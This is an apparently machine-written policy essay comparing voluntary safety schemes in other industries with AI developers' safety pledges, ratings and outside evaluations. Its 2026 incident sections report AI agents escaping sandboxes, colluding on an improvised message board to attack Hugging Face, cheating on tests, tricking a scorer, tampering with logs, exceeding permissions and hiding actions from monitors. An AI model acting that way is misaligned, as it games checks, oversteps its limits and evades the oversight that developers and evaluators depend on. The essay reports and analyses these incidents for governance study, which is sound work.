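In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Western clothing brands had been sending auditors to Bangladeshi factories for years. Some factories in Rana Plaza had been through such audits, which did not check whether the building was structurally sound.

Within weeks, brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. No law required brands to sign, but those that did had to require their suppliers to accept independent inspections and make repairs, help ensure that the suppliers could afford the work, and stop buying from any that refused. A union could take a brand that broke these promises to binding arbitration and enforce the result in the courts of the brand's home country. The Accord resembles the pledges in Han and colleagues' race model,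 which developers are free to refuse but face sanctions for breaking.

More than 200 brands eventually signed the Accord, covering about 1,600 factories. The first inspections, at about 1,100 of those factories, found more than 80,000 safety hazards, such as locked exits and overloaded floors. By the Accord's own count, factories had repaired about 85% of the hazards from initial inspections when the first agreement ended in 2018, though fewer than one factory in five had finished all its repairs.

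A group of mostly North American companies, including Walmart and Gap, set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety instead. It also inspected factories, published results and cut off suppliers that failed to make repairs. But unions were not parties to the agreement and could not take a member to arbitration. When the Alliance closed at the end of 2018, it reported that its roughly 700 factories had completed 93% of their repairs and that more than 400 had finished theirs.

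On these figures, the Alliance did at least as well as the Accord, though it was less binding. The comparison is rough, because each scheme counted its own repairs and the Alliance's final figures came several months later. The Alliance's factories may also have been larger or better funded, and suspending factories that refuse repairs raises the average repair rate among the rest. Many factories supplied brands in both schemes, so an Accord inspection could improve the Alliance's results too. In either scheme, a factory that refused repairs risked losing its export orders, which may have mattered more to its owner than whether a union could sue the brands it supplied.

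Arbitration was more important for holding the brands to their commitments. In 2016 two global unions brought cases against two brands that they accused of failing to make suppliers carry out repairs on time. Both brands settled, and one agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly for repairs. The Accord also lasted longer than the Alliance, which ended after five years as planned. Brands and unions renewed the Accord in 2018 and replaced it in 2021 with an international agreement that has since expanded to Pakistan.

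### Which conditions recur

Fingerprint bureaux missed a deadline after years of help and encouragement, then hurried to meet a legally binding one, so it is hard to argue that they had only needed more time. But none of these histories can show how many wrongful convictions, reactor accidents or factory deaths a scheme prevented. Writers also tend to choose famous cases, and INPO became famous partly because people thought it had worked.

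In each case, organisations changed most when an outsider could penalise them for refusing. A regulator could close a nuclear operator's plant, and customers could take their orders away from Bangladeshi factories. The English police faced less pressure because they were often their own forensic supplier, and when they did buy from companies they could choose an unaccredited one.

In both the nuclear and garment industries, a disaster helped bring companies together, since every company had reason to fear the next one. Forensic errors usually come to light one case at a time, and the public seldom blames every laboratory for them. An industry may therefore need mandatory regulation more when its failures are scattered and hard to trace than when they are widely publicized.

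Funding also made a difference. The Accord required brands to help factories afford repairs. English police forces had to pay for accreditation from the same budgets that funded patrols and detectives, and when a law set a deadline for accrediting fingerprint work, they found some of the money by slowing down their digital work.

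## What AI developers did with their voluntary safety commitments

Since 2023, the largest AI developers have made three sets of safety promises to governments. None includes a penalty for breaking them. In that respect they are closer to Responsible Care in its early years than to the Bangladesh Accord, which let a union take a brand to arbitration.

### What the companies promised

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists the commitments. The companies promised to have people try to provoke dangerous behaviour from new models, a practice called red-teaming. They also promised to share information about risks with one another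 and with governments, and to guard their model weights, the files of numbers a thief would need to run a model. They would reward outsiders who reported flaws, label AI-generated sound and images, publish each model's abilities and limits, study harms to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

The July version of these commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then available, and the September version applied only to models more powerful than the company's own best model. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything about what they had done.

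At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including some from outside the United States, such as Mistral in France and Zhipu (now Z.ai) in China. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to say what level of risk it would regard as intolerable, which it decided for itself. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that level.

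The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, is a single page. President Trump signed it with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces its four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and stop them from hacking into other systems.
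2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company assesses the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the National Law Review points out that it has no penalties and no agency to supervise it. The accord does not say who is qualified to be an auditor or how independent auditors must be, and it does not require companies to publish audit results. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign it, although Microsoft had signed both earlier sets of commitments.

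The accord originally had no deadlines. The White House announced some on 3 December 2026, after officials met the signatories. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim" to have the board committee meet by the January deadline.

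| Commitments | Companies | Central promise | What each company must publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | 16 by July 2024 | Test, protect and report on new models | Reports on what its models can and cannot do |
| Seoul, 2024 | 16 at the launch | Stop if a model's risks exceed the company's own limits | A safety framework |
| White House, 2026 | 6 | Internal controls with three layers of checks | No audit results |

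### Scores on the 2023 commitments

Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insiders who might steal a model. They searched for evidence in documents that the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately answered every question for each company. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest. Random guessing would give about 50% agreement, so the wording of the commitments left a lot of room for judgement.

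The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average score for this commitment as 17% in one place and 23% in another. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, a data analysis company, which gets 0% in the first and 100% in the second. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies published no evidence of protecting their weights. The companies also scored poorly on rewarding outsiders for reporting flaws (34%) and on red-teaming (35%).

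The companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92%, but half of them made no such products and automatically received full marks. The other half averaged 84%. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps advertise the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information about risks with the government.

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety work, averaged 74%, while the other companies averaged 41%. These gaps could easily be selection effects. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first companies to sign already worked in ways that suited the commitments. Nobody scored the companies before July 2023, and the study includes no company that refused to sign, so it cannot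 show whether the commitments changed anyone's behaviour.

### What public documents leave out

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have acted. A developer that keeps its weights on isolated machines and tells nobody how would score lower than one that publishes a reassuring page about security but gives half its staff access to the weights. Secrecy is sometimes sensible, since detailed descriptions of security measures can help attackers. But Wang and colleagues note that for each security question, at least one company disclosed enough to satisfy it, so the others could probably reveal more than they do.

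A company can also score well despite a poor record. Meta got the mark for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child abuse. Wang and colleagues chose to credit any genuine step, whatever else the company was doing. They sometimes rejected companies' own claims. Salesforce, for example, cited its rewards for people who find software bugs, but did not say that the scheme covered its AI systems.

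Published documents may omit the most important failures. In October 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, said they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. One could have let AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. A researcher could not have discovered these weaknesses from OpenAI's website. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the repairs.

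Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments define success precisely, suit each company's business and let the public check progress. The December deadlines make the accord more precise than the 2023 commitments. Outsiders may be able to find out whether a company has hired an auditor on time, but they have no right to know what the auditor found.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates more broadly how responsibly each company behaves, as judged by independent experts. Its July 2026 edition covers nine developers and uses 37 indicators in six areas. Researchers gathered evidence up to 3 June from public sources and from a questionnaire, which five of the nine companies returned. Seven outside reviewers, mostly academics, then graded the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

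| Company | Overall grade (score) | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F |

Every company did badly on existential safety, which covers plans and research for keeping control of AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. Reviewers also complained that hardly any company let truly independent experts review its safety tests, and that no company had run controlled trials of how much its flagship model would help a person cause serious harm.

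Four companies had lower overall grades than in the previous edition, and only Meta had a higher one. Some of these differences may have come from changes to the index, which had a new reviewer and two new indicators, on serious incidents and military use. Reviewers could also decide how much weight to give each indicator.

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and its opinions affect what it measures. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a call to ban the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it would be safe. A company that tests its models carefully could still lose marks for opposing such a ban. The institute also admits it cannot verify what companies say about themselves.

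The index also reports which companies had published a safety framework, a finding that does not depend on anyone's grading. By signing the Seoul commitments, Mistral and Z.ai promised to publish one by February 2025, but neither had done so sixteen months after that deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published one, and the index notes that they released or updated fuller versions as legal deadlines approached in America and Europe.

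Some signatories missed a voluntary deadline and others did more work as a legal deadline approached, much like the English fingerprint bureaux. The resemblance is only partial, because most of the large American developers had published something before any law required it.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to stop training more capable models if it did not have adequate safeguards for them. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that promise with a commitment to consider a pause, depending on what competitors are doing. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace, and the world may end up less safe.

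In April 2025, OpenAI had already added a clause to its safety framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall danger. These conditions limit the clause, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

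According to the Future of Life Institute, reviewers concluded that Google DeepMind and Meta had also retreated from earlier promises to pause. One reviewer said Anthropic's change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the same retreat but relied on the index, so it is not independent confirmation.

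There is a good argument for making a promise conditional. If Anthropic stopped and its customers moved to a developer with weaker safeguards, the public might gain little. In Gan's model, a laboratory achieves much less by slowing down alone than a rule for everyone would. The pledges in Han and colleagues' race model are conditional too. An honest conditional promise may also be better than an absolute one that the company would abandon under pressure.

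Competition is the reason for the promise. Without rivals, a developer could take as long as it liked over safety and lose little. A pledge that lapses when a rival pulls ahead therefore gives the least protection when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. If every developer has such a clause, one reckless release could allow all the others to lower their standards in turn, even if each would rather not. Each company would also be judging its rivals' safeguards from the outside, with the same incomplete documents that Wang and colleagues had to use.

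The index records changes to what companies say they will do, and a weaker promise does not prove that a company has weakened its safeguards. The index does not identify any model that Anthropic or OpenAI released in 2026 but would have had to hold back under the old wording.

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed having the option to slow down or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that these offers apply only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on terms that each can verify. No company offered to go first, and the proposals do not specify what would start or end a pause. The two racing firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can reach the same deadlock.

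### Pauses that no law required

In practice, two companies did pause alone in the second half of 2026, for limited periods and after specific problems.

OpenAI's announcements, including *Path to Astra* (September 2026), describe its first pause, which followed a July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August OpenAI said that it had stopped some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks.

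In September, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents attack its defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped from their restricted environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI said the agents had found no route that an agent could trivially exploit while evading its monitors. The company fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October.

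Reuters reported in September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions.

These decisions are evidence that some unilateral restraint is possible despite competition. OpenAI stopped training its best models without waiting for Google or Anthropic to agree. But the September pause lasted only 11 days, about 2% of the 18 months that the most dangerous stretch of AI progress takes in Gan's full-speed scenario. A company that can withstand two weeks of repairs may still be unable to withstand the years of delay that Gan's common rule would impose.

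The incidents also exposed a gap in the older commitments. The 2023 promises concentrated on making products safe before public release, but the model that reached the internet in September was a research model that customers had never used. A company could have kept every promise about testing before release and still had this accident. The 2026 accord does cover training, and it includes a provision that companies prevent their models from hacking into other systems, which the recent incidents may well have prompted.

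### Why the companies held back

Self-interest is enough to explain much of this restraint. If an agent breaks into another business, its developer can lose customers and face lawsuits. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A similar motive may explain why Responsible Care did better on accidents than on routine pollution. A danger that had not yet caused an embarrassing incident might not have led to a pause.

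Customers probably had more influence on the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra than on the pauses in training, because a business that gives an agent access to its email or accounts will soon notice if the agent exceeds its instructions. The fault is more like bad coffee, which customers notice for themselves, than a missing membrane hidden behind tiles.

Publicity may have made carrying on riskier for companies, because another incident after the July break-in would have looked like negligence. But publicity doesn't fully explain their behavior, since they also chose to reveal problems that outsiders might never have discovered. They may have done so out of honesty, or to appear responsible before the news came out anyway.

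The influence of rivals is harder to judge. OpenAI and Anthropic both restricted their training in August, so each lost less ground than if it had done so alone. There is no good evidence that they coordinated, or that either would have continued without restrictions if the other had. Both companies had recent security failures, which are a simpler explanation.

Staff can make it risky for a company to ignore its own promises, because they know what happens inside. Outsiders cannot see their influence on the pauses, but the Future of Life Institute's index gives some idea of how far they can object. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy, and reviewers thought OpenAI's record did not match its policy. The institute also reports that OpenAI's leaders can overrule its internal safety advisory group, and that it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release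 without its executives' agreement.

AI developers faced the prospect of legislation throughout, and laws were already coming into force in some places. The timing fits King's view that industry schemes work when members fear a law or a campaign. But the accidents, the publicity and the political pressure all came within about three months, so their effects cannot be separated by timing. A pause in a year without such events, over a danger that threatened only outsiders, would be much better evidence that companies will restrain themselves without a law.

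### The case for voluntary commitments

Voluntary commitments let companies experiment while the science is immature, and in 2023 nobody knew what a good safety framework should contain. Wang and colleagues say that without the threat of legal penalties, companies can try different methods and pursue goals other than minimising their legal risk. They can also use one approach across countries with different laws. Anthropic's framework gave other developers, and later legislators, something to copy or improve.

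Critics can reply that an experiment should produce results. Almost three years after the first framework, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that companies still rarely stated in numbers how much risk would trigger stronger safeguards. Companies have revised their frameworks several times, but some revisions loosened their promises. Others can learn from the experiment only if companies publish what happened, and the accord includes no commitment to do so.

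Supporters also value flexibility, since a detailed technical rule written today might be obsolete within a year. The National Law Review suggests that a requirement for effective controls and independent testing would last longer than instructions on how to build a model. But this argument is about how detailed a rule should be, and a law can also set general duties. The accord itself says that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

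The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, argues that a voluntary public promise can have legal force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, can act against companies that deceive their customers. If a company falsely announces that an outside auditor checks its controls, the FTC might treat that as deception. A voluntary scheme could then carry a real penalty. Audits might also help a court decide whether harm came from recklessness or an unforeseen danger.

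This kind of enforcement works best against a clear lie. It is much weaker against a company that changes its promise before breaking it, as Anthropic did openly with its pledge to pause. It also gives lawyers a reason to recommend vague wording, because a claim to have "robust" controls is harder to disprove than a claim to have run a stated number of tests. The Cato Institute itself asks which agency or document would decide whether controls are robust. The FTC would normally also have to show that a false statement was likely to influence customers' choices, which may be difficult when the promise was meant to protect people who never bought the product.

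The think tank also worries that the accord does not limit how the government may respond to a breach. Officials could fine one company, restrict another's exports and ignore a third. A law with defined duties and penalties would better protect developers from arbitrary treatment, and companies themselves might accept this argument for legislation.

The FTC's power over broken promises also does not cover companies that never made any. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud signed none of the three sets of commitments, and a new developer could also decline to sign. The Cato Institute suggests that courts might eventually treat the accord as the whole industry's normal standard of care, so that even a company that hadn't signed could be liable for ignoring it. Someone would first have to bring a case and win it, probably after the harm had occurred.

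## Outside evaluation of AI developers by agreement

To check whether a developer keeps its safety promises, an outsider usually needs access to models, records and staff that only the developer can provide. Some developers grant part of this access by private agreement, and the terms determine how much the evaluator can learn and make public.

### How an outside evaluation works

The developer chooses the evaluator and typically invites it to test a new model before release. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4 and lets the testers use their own methods. The teams that tested GPT-5 examined whether it could carry out cyberattacks, plan laboratory experiments or undermine human oversight, among other things.

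*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how outside evaluation by agreement worked at the end of 2025. Most evaluators had the same access as an ordinary customer, so they could send prompts to a model and read its answers but could not look inside it. They concentrated on what models could do and paid little attention to how the company was run. Companies often changed a system after the test without inviting the evaluator back. The contracts were confidential, and some developers did not name their evaluators. Developers could also influence the timing and scope of an evaluation and what the evaluator published.

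Evaluators relied on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money, though METR's standard policy is to take no payment from a developer for an independent assessment.

Some evaluators also review a company's own safety arguments. METR (2026) reviewed the section of an Anthropic risk report on whether Anthropic's models could cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR published its original review and an updated one that took account of Anthropic's planned changes, with an appendix on the differences. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed companies instead of single models, including whether the AI agents inside them had the means, motive and opportunity to start running without human knowledge or permission.

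### Four levels of assurance

A customer who hears that outsiders have tested a model cannot tell whether the testers spent three weeks typing prompts or six months reading internal records. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to make the difference clear. They also give cost figures, which they describe as loose estimates.

| Level | Duration | Access | Cost | What auditors could still miss |
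|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system and some internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Anything the company conceals, and its other systems |
| 2, moderate | Months | Deeper technical access, training records and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Sophisticated fraud, and problems outside their samples |
| 3, high | Several years | All models, with authority to examine any part of the company | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
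| 4, very high | Continuous | As level 3, with tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At level 1, auditors rely largely on what the company tells them about how it operates. At level 2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, repeating some of the company's tests and checking that the model they examined is the one customers use. Level 3 auditors must be paid by someone other than the company. Level 4 draws on arms control, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that it might one day be used to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

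They recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4. They consider METR's review of Anthropic's earlier report on the risk of sabotage by its models to be one of the first level 1 audits.

Deeper access makes leaks more likely, so the paper suggests that auditors work on the developer's premises or on monitored devices. But the developer should not be able to watch the tests, because it could then train its model on the questions. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, auditors should count the refusal against it, as auditors do in other fields.

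Several of these recommendations come from failures in other industries. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning against letting manufacturers certify too much of their own work, and Enron and Wirecard as cases in which auditors depended on a few large clients. Computer security is a more encouraging example, because companies hire testers to break into their systems by any route they can find, which reveals weaknesses that a checklist would miss. Brundage and colleagues also propose a body to inspect the auditors, like the one the United States created for financial auditors after Enron. They urge progress by the end of 2026 towards a system in which audited companies do not pay their auditors directly.

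*Frontier AI Auditing* is a proposal and does not measure whether audits at any level reduce harm. Its authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who know the work well but whose organisations could gain from more of it. AI audits could achieve as little as certification did in Responsible Care if auditors read safety policies but seldom tested models.

### The breach of Hugging Face

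In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Each agent worked in a separate sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep it away from other systems. Greenblatt (2026), one of the outsiders who later investigated, reports that within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that worked throughout the test. They then spent days trying to trick the automatic scorer into accepting their cheating, and also tried to tamper with logs.

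SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that about 1,200 agents used a message board they had improvised on a shared software server without OpenAI's authorisation, and about 700 of them worked together to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

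Testing a finished model before release would probably have missed this. The main model involved, which the investigators call HPIM, was internal. An evaluator who tested its agents one at a time would have found no message board, because that required many agents and a shared server. The evaluator might have seen that the model cheated on difficult tasks, but not that OpenAI would fail to notice 1,200 agents cheating together.

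Six months earlier, Brundage and colleagues had warned of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor reaches a correct conclusion about one part of a company and treats it as true of the whole. A developer may use a riskier model internally than the one it sells, and parts that are safe alone may be dangerous in combination. Both problems arose at OpenAI. They also warn that a company may change a system's settings after an audit, or protect its public product well while leaving its model weights vulnerable to theft.

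### An investigation on OpenAI's terms

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine what its agents had done, and separately engaged the security company CrowdStrike to check key findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent six days at OpenAI. The plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data. METR says in its summary of the investigation that it took no payment, but OpenAI let the investigators use AI models for free, which METR estimated would have cost about $400,000 at normal prices.

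The investigation changed the explanation of the agents' behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* had described the attack as an attempt to steal solutions to the test. The investigators found that the agents already had a way to cheat and put much of their effort into getting past the scorer. They estimated that 30% to 40% of the programs in the test were impossible to break into by the intended route, which may have encouraged cheating. They also found that agents rarely seemed to be hiding from people, and that one recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part.

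OpenAI limited the investigation mostly to events between 7 and 13 July. It excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. The investigators could not question HPIM because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI could also redact the report, though Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they note in the text.

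Readers argued about these limits in a LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*. One complained that the investigators could answer only seven agreed questions, which did not include why the behaviour arose or whether it was part of a wider pattern. Another said nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could edit it and decline to invite the same people next time. Others thought it was much better than having only OpenAI's account. The investigators' statement about redactions addresses part of the criticism, but they cannot remove the pressure of needing another invitation.

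METR had already called for companies to log such incidents and open the most serious to deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers. In November, California sued OpenAI. California's attorney general said the Hugging Face breach was only one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If he is right, the problem was much larger than what outsiders examined, which covered about a week.

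### The September pledges

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise that day. Evaluators who work this way are called embedded evaluators.

OpenAI had just tried a more restrictive version of outside evaluation. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. OpenAI escorted the researchers on site and gave them devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

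Six days after the pledges, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations called for better terms in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). In brief, its conditions are:

1. Evaluators are independent of the company and have full editorial control.
2. The company brings in several organisations with different expertise.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms, subject only to narrow redactions with a time limit, and can speak directly to the board.
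4. Evaluators have protection from retaliation, including funding that does not depend on pleasing the company.
5. Evaluators have the same access as senior staff doing similar work, except to sensitive data that belongs to customers or other outsiders.

According to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story published by NDTV, both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic became more flexible as the negotiations went on.

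### The autumn agreements compared

Anthropic announced its arrangements on 15 October, and OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November.

| Agreement | What the evaluator examines | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic with METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
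| Anthropic with SecureBio | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | More limited | Anthropic must approve it |
| OpenAI with Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Agreed models and periods, and staff whom OpenAI selects | Two reports, with redactions of confidential evidence |
| OpenAI with METR | Misbehaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run, then its monitoring | Agreed model versions and records | Findings, after redactions |
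| OpenAI with Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | "Deep access", without a precise definition | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
| OpenAI with Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approves | Findings, after redactions |

Six METR staff have office space and company computers at Anthropic. Customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture are off limits to them. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* says Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the team as they would with a colleague. Anthropic withholds the architecture because METR may also work for its competitors, but says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it. Other METR staff cannot see the team's work, even if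 they collaborate with Anthropic on something else.

METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed. SecureBio, by contrast, needs permission to publish. It is in the lowest of three access tiers that Anthropic is developing, where evaluators do only narrow investigations. Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights later. It has also announced work on evaluations and adversarial testing with Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture.

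Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. The most important difference is that a bank cannot choose its examiners.

OpenAI is giving six Apollo researchers four months to assess four of its claims. Two of these are that training did not reward models for subverting their developer, and that OpenAI's monitoring would detect the reasoning behind any attempt to do so. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it simply because it is unfavourable.

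Apollo also faces a restriction on publishing what OpenAI employees tell it, according to its announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

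METR sets its own priorities at OpenAI, but its first assessment covers only one training run. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, points to a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR had proposed to cover more.

The financial terms are less clear. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, Anthropic requires evaluators to be independent, which rules out owning its shares or taking funding from it. Neither ITPro nor Mother Jones reports whether OpenAI is paying Apollo, Goodfire or Transluce. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

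Anthropic's agreement with METR comes close to Amodei's pledge. It falls short of the Forum's condition on access because it excludes model architecture, which is Anthropic's own information rather than a customer's. SecureBio's agreement is further from meeting the conditions, since SecureBio needs permission to publish and so does not have editorial control. OpenAI did well at bringing in different kinds of expertise, working with four organisations at once, but its limits on models, periods and staff are hard to reconcile with Altman's promise of "employee-like access".

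Transluce's chief executive signed the Forum's letter in a personal capacity. Two months later, Transluce accepted access limited to people and material OpenAI had approved in advance. It may reasonably have preferred a limited assessment to none, but its decision also suggests that evaluators have little power to insist on their own minimum terms.

### OpenAI's reply and the dismissed staff

Much of the criticism concerned informal contact with employees, who can tell an evaluator about problems it had not thought to look for. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees at all. None could read Slack, the employees' messaging system. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches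 Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which could discourage employees from reporting problems discreetly.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and request official statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that mattered most for checking its main safety claims. Anthropic's agreement with METR shows that a developer can grant much wider access from the start, though a first phase may well need limits and Anthropic's other partnerships are also narrow.

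OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees made the dispute more bitter. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the two organisations that investigated the Hugging Face breach. After they were dismissed, the three said they feared that OpenAI was retreating from its promise. Korbak called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI defended the programme in a statement to the broadcaster, whose report does not include the company's reasons for the dismissals. The timing may worry other staff who work with evaluators, but it does not establish that OpenAI dismissed anyone for working with them.

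### Voluntary testing by governments

Government testers do not lose fees by being strict. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements with two public bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute.

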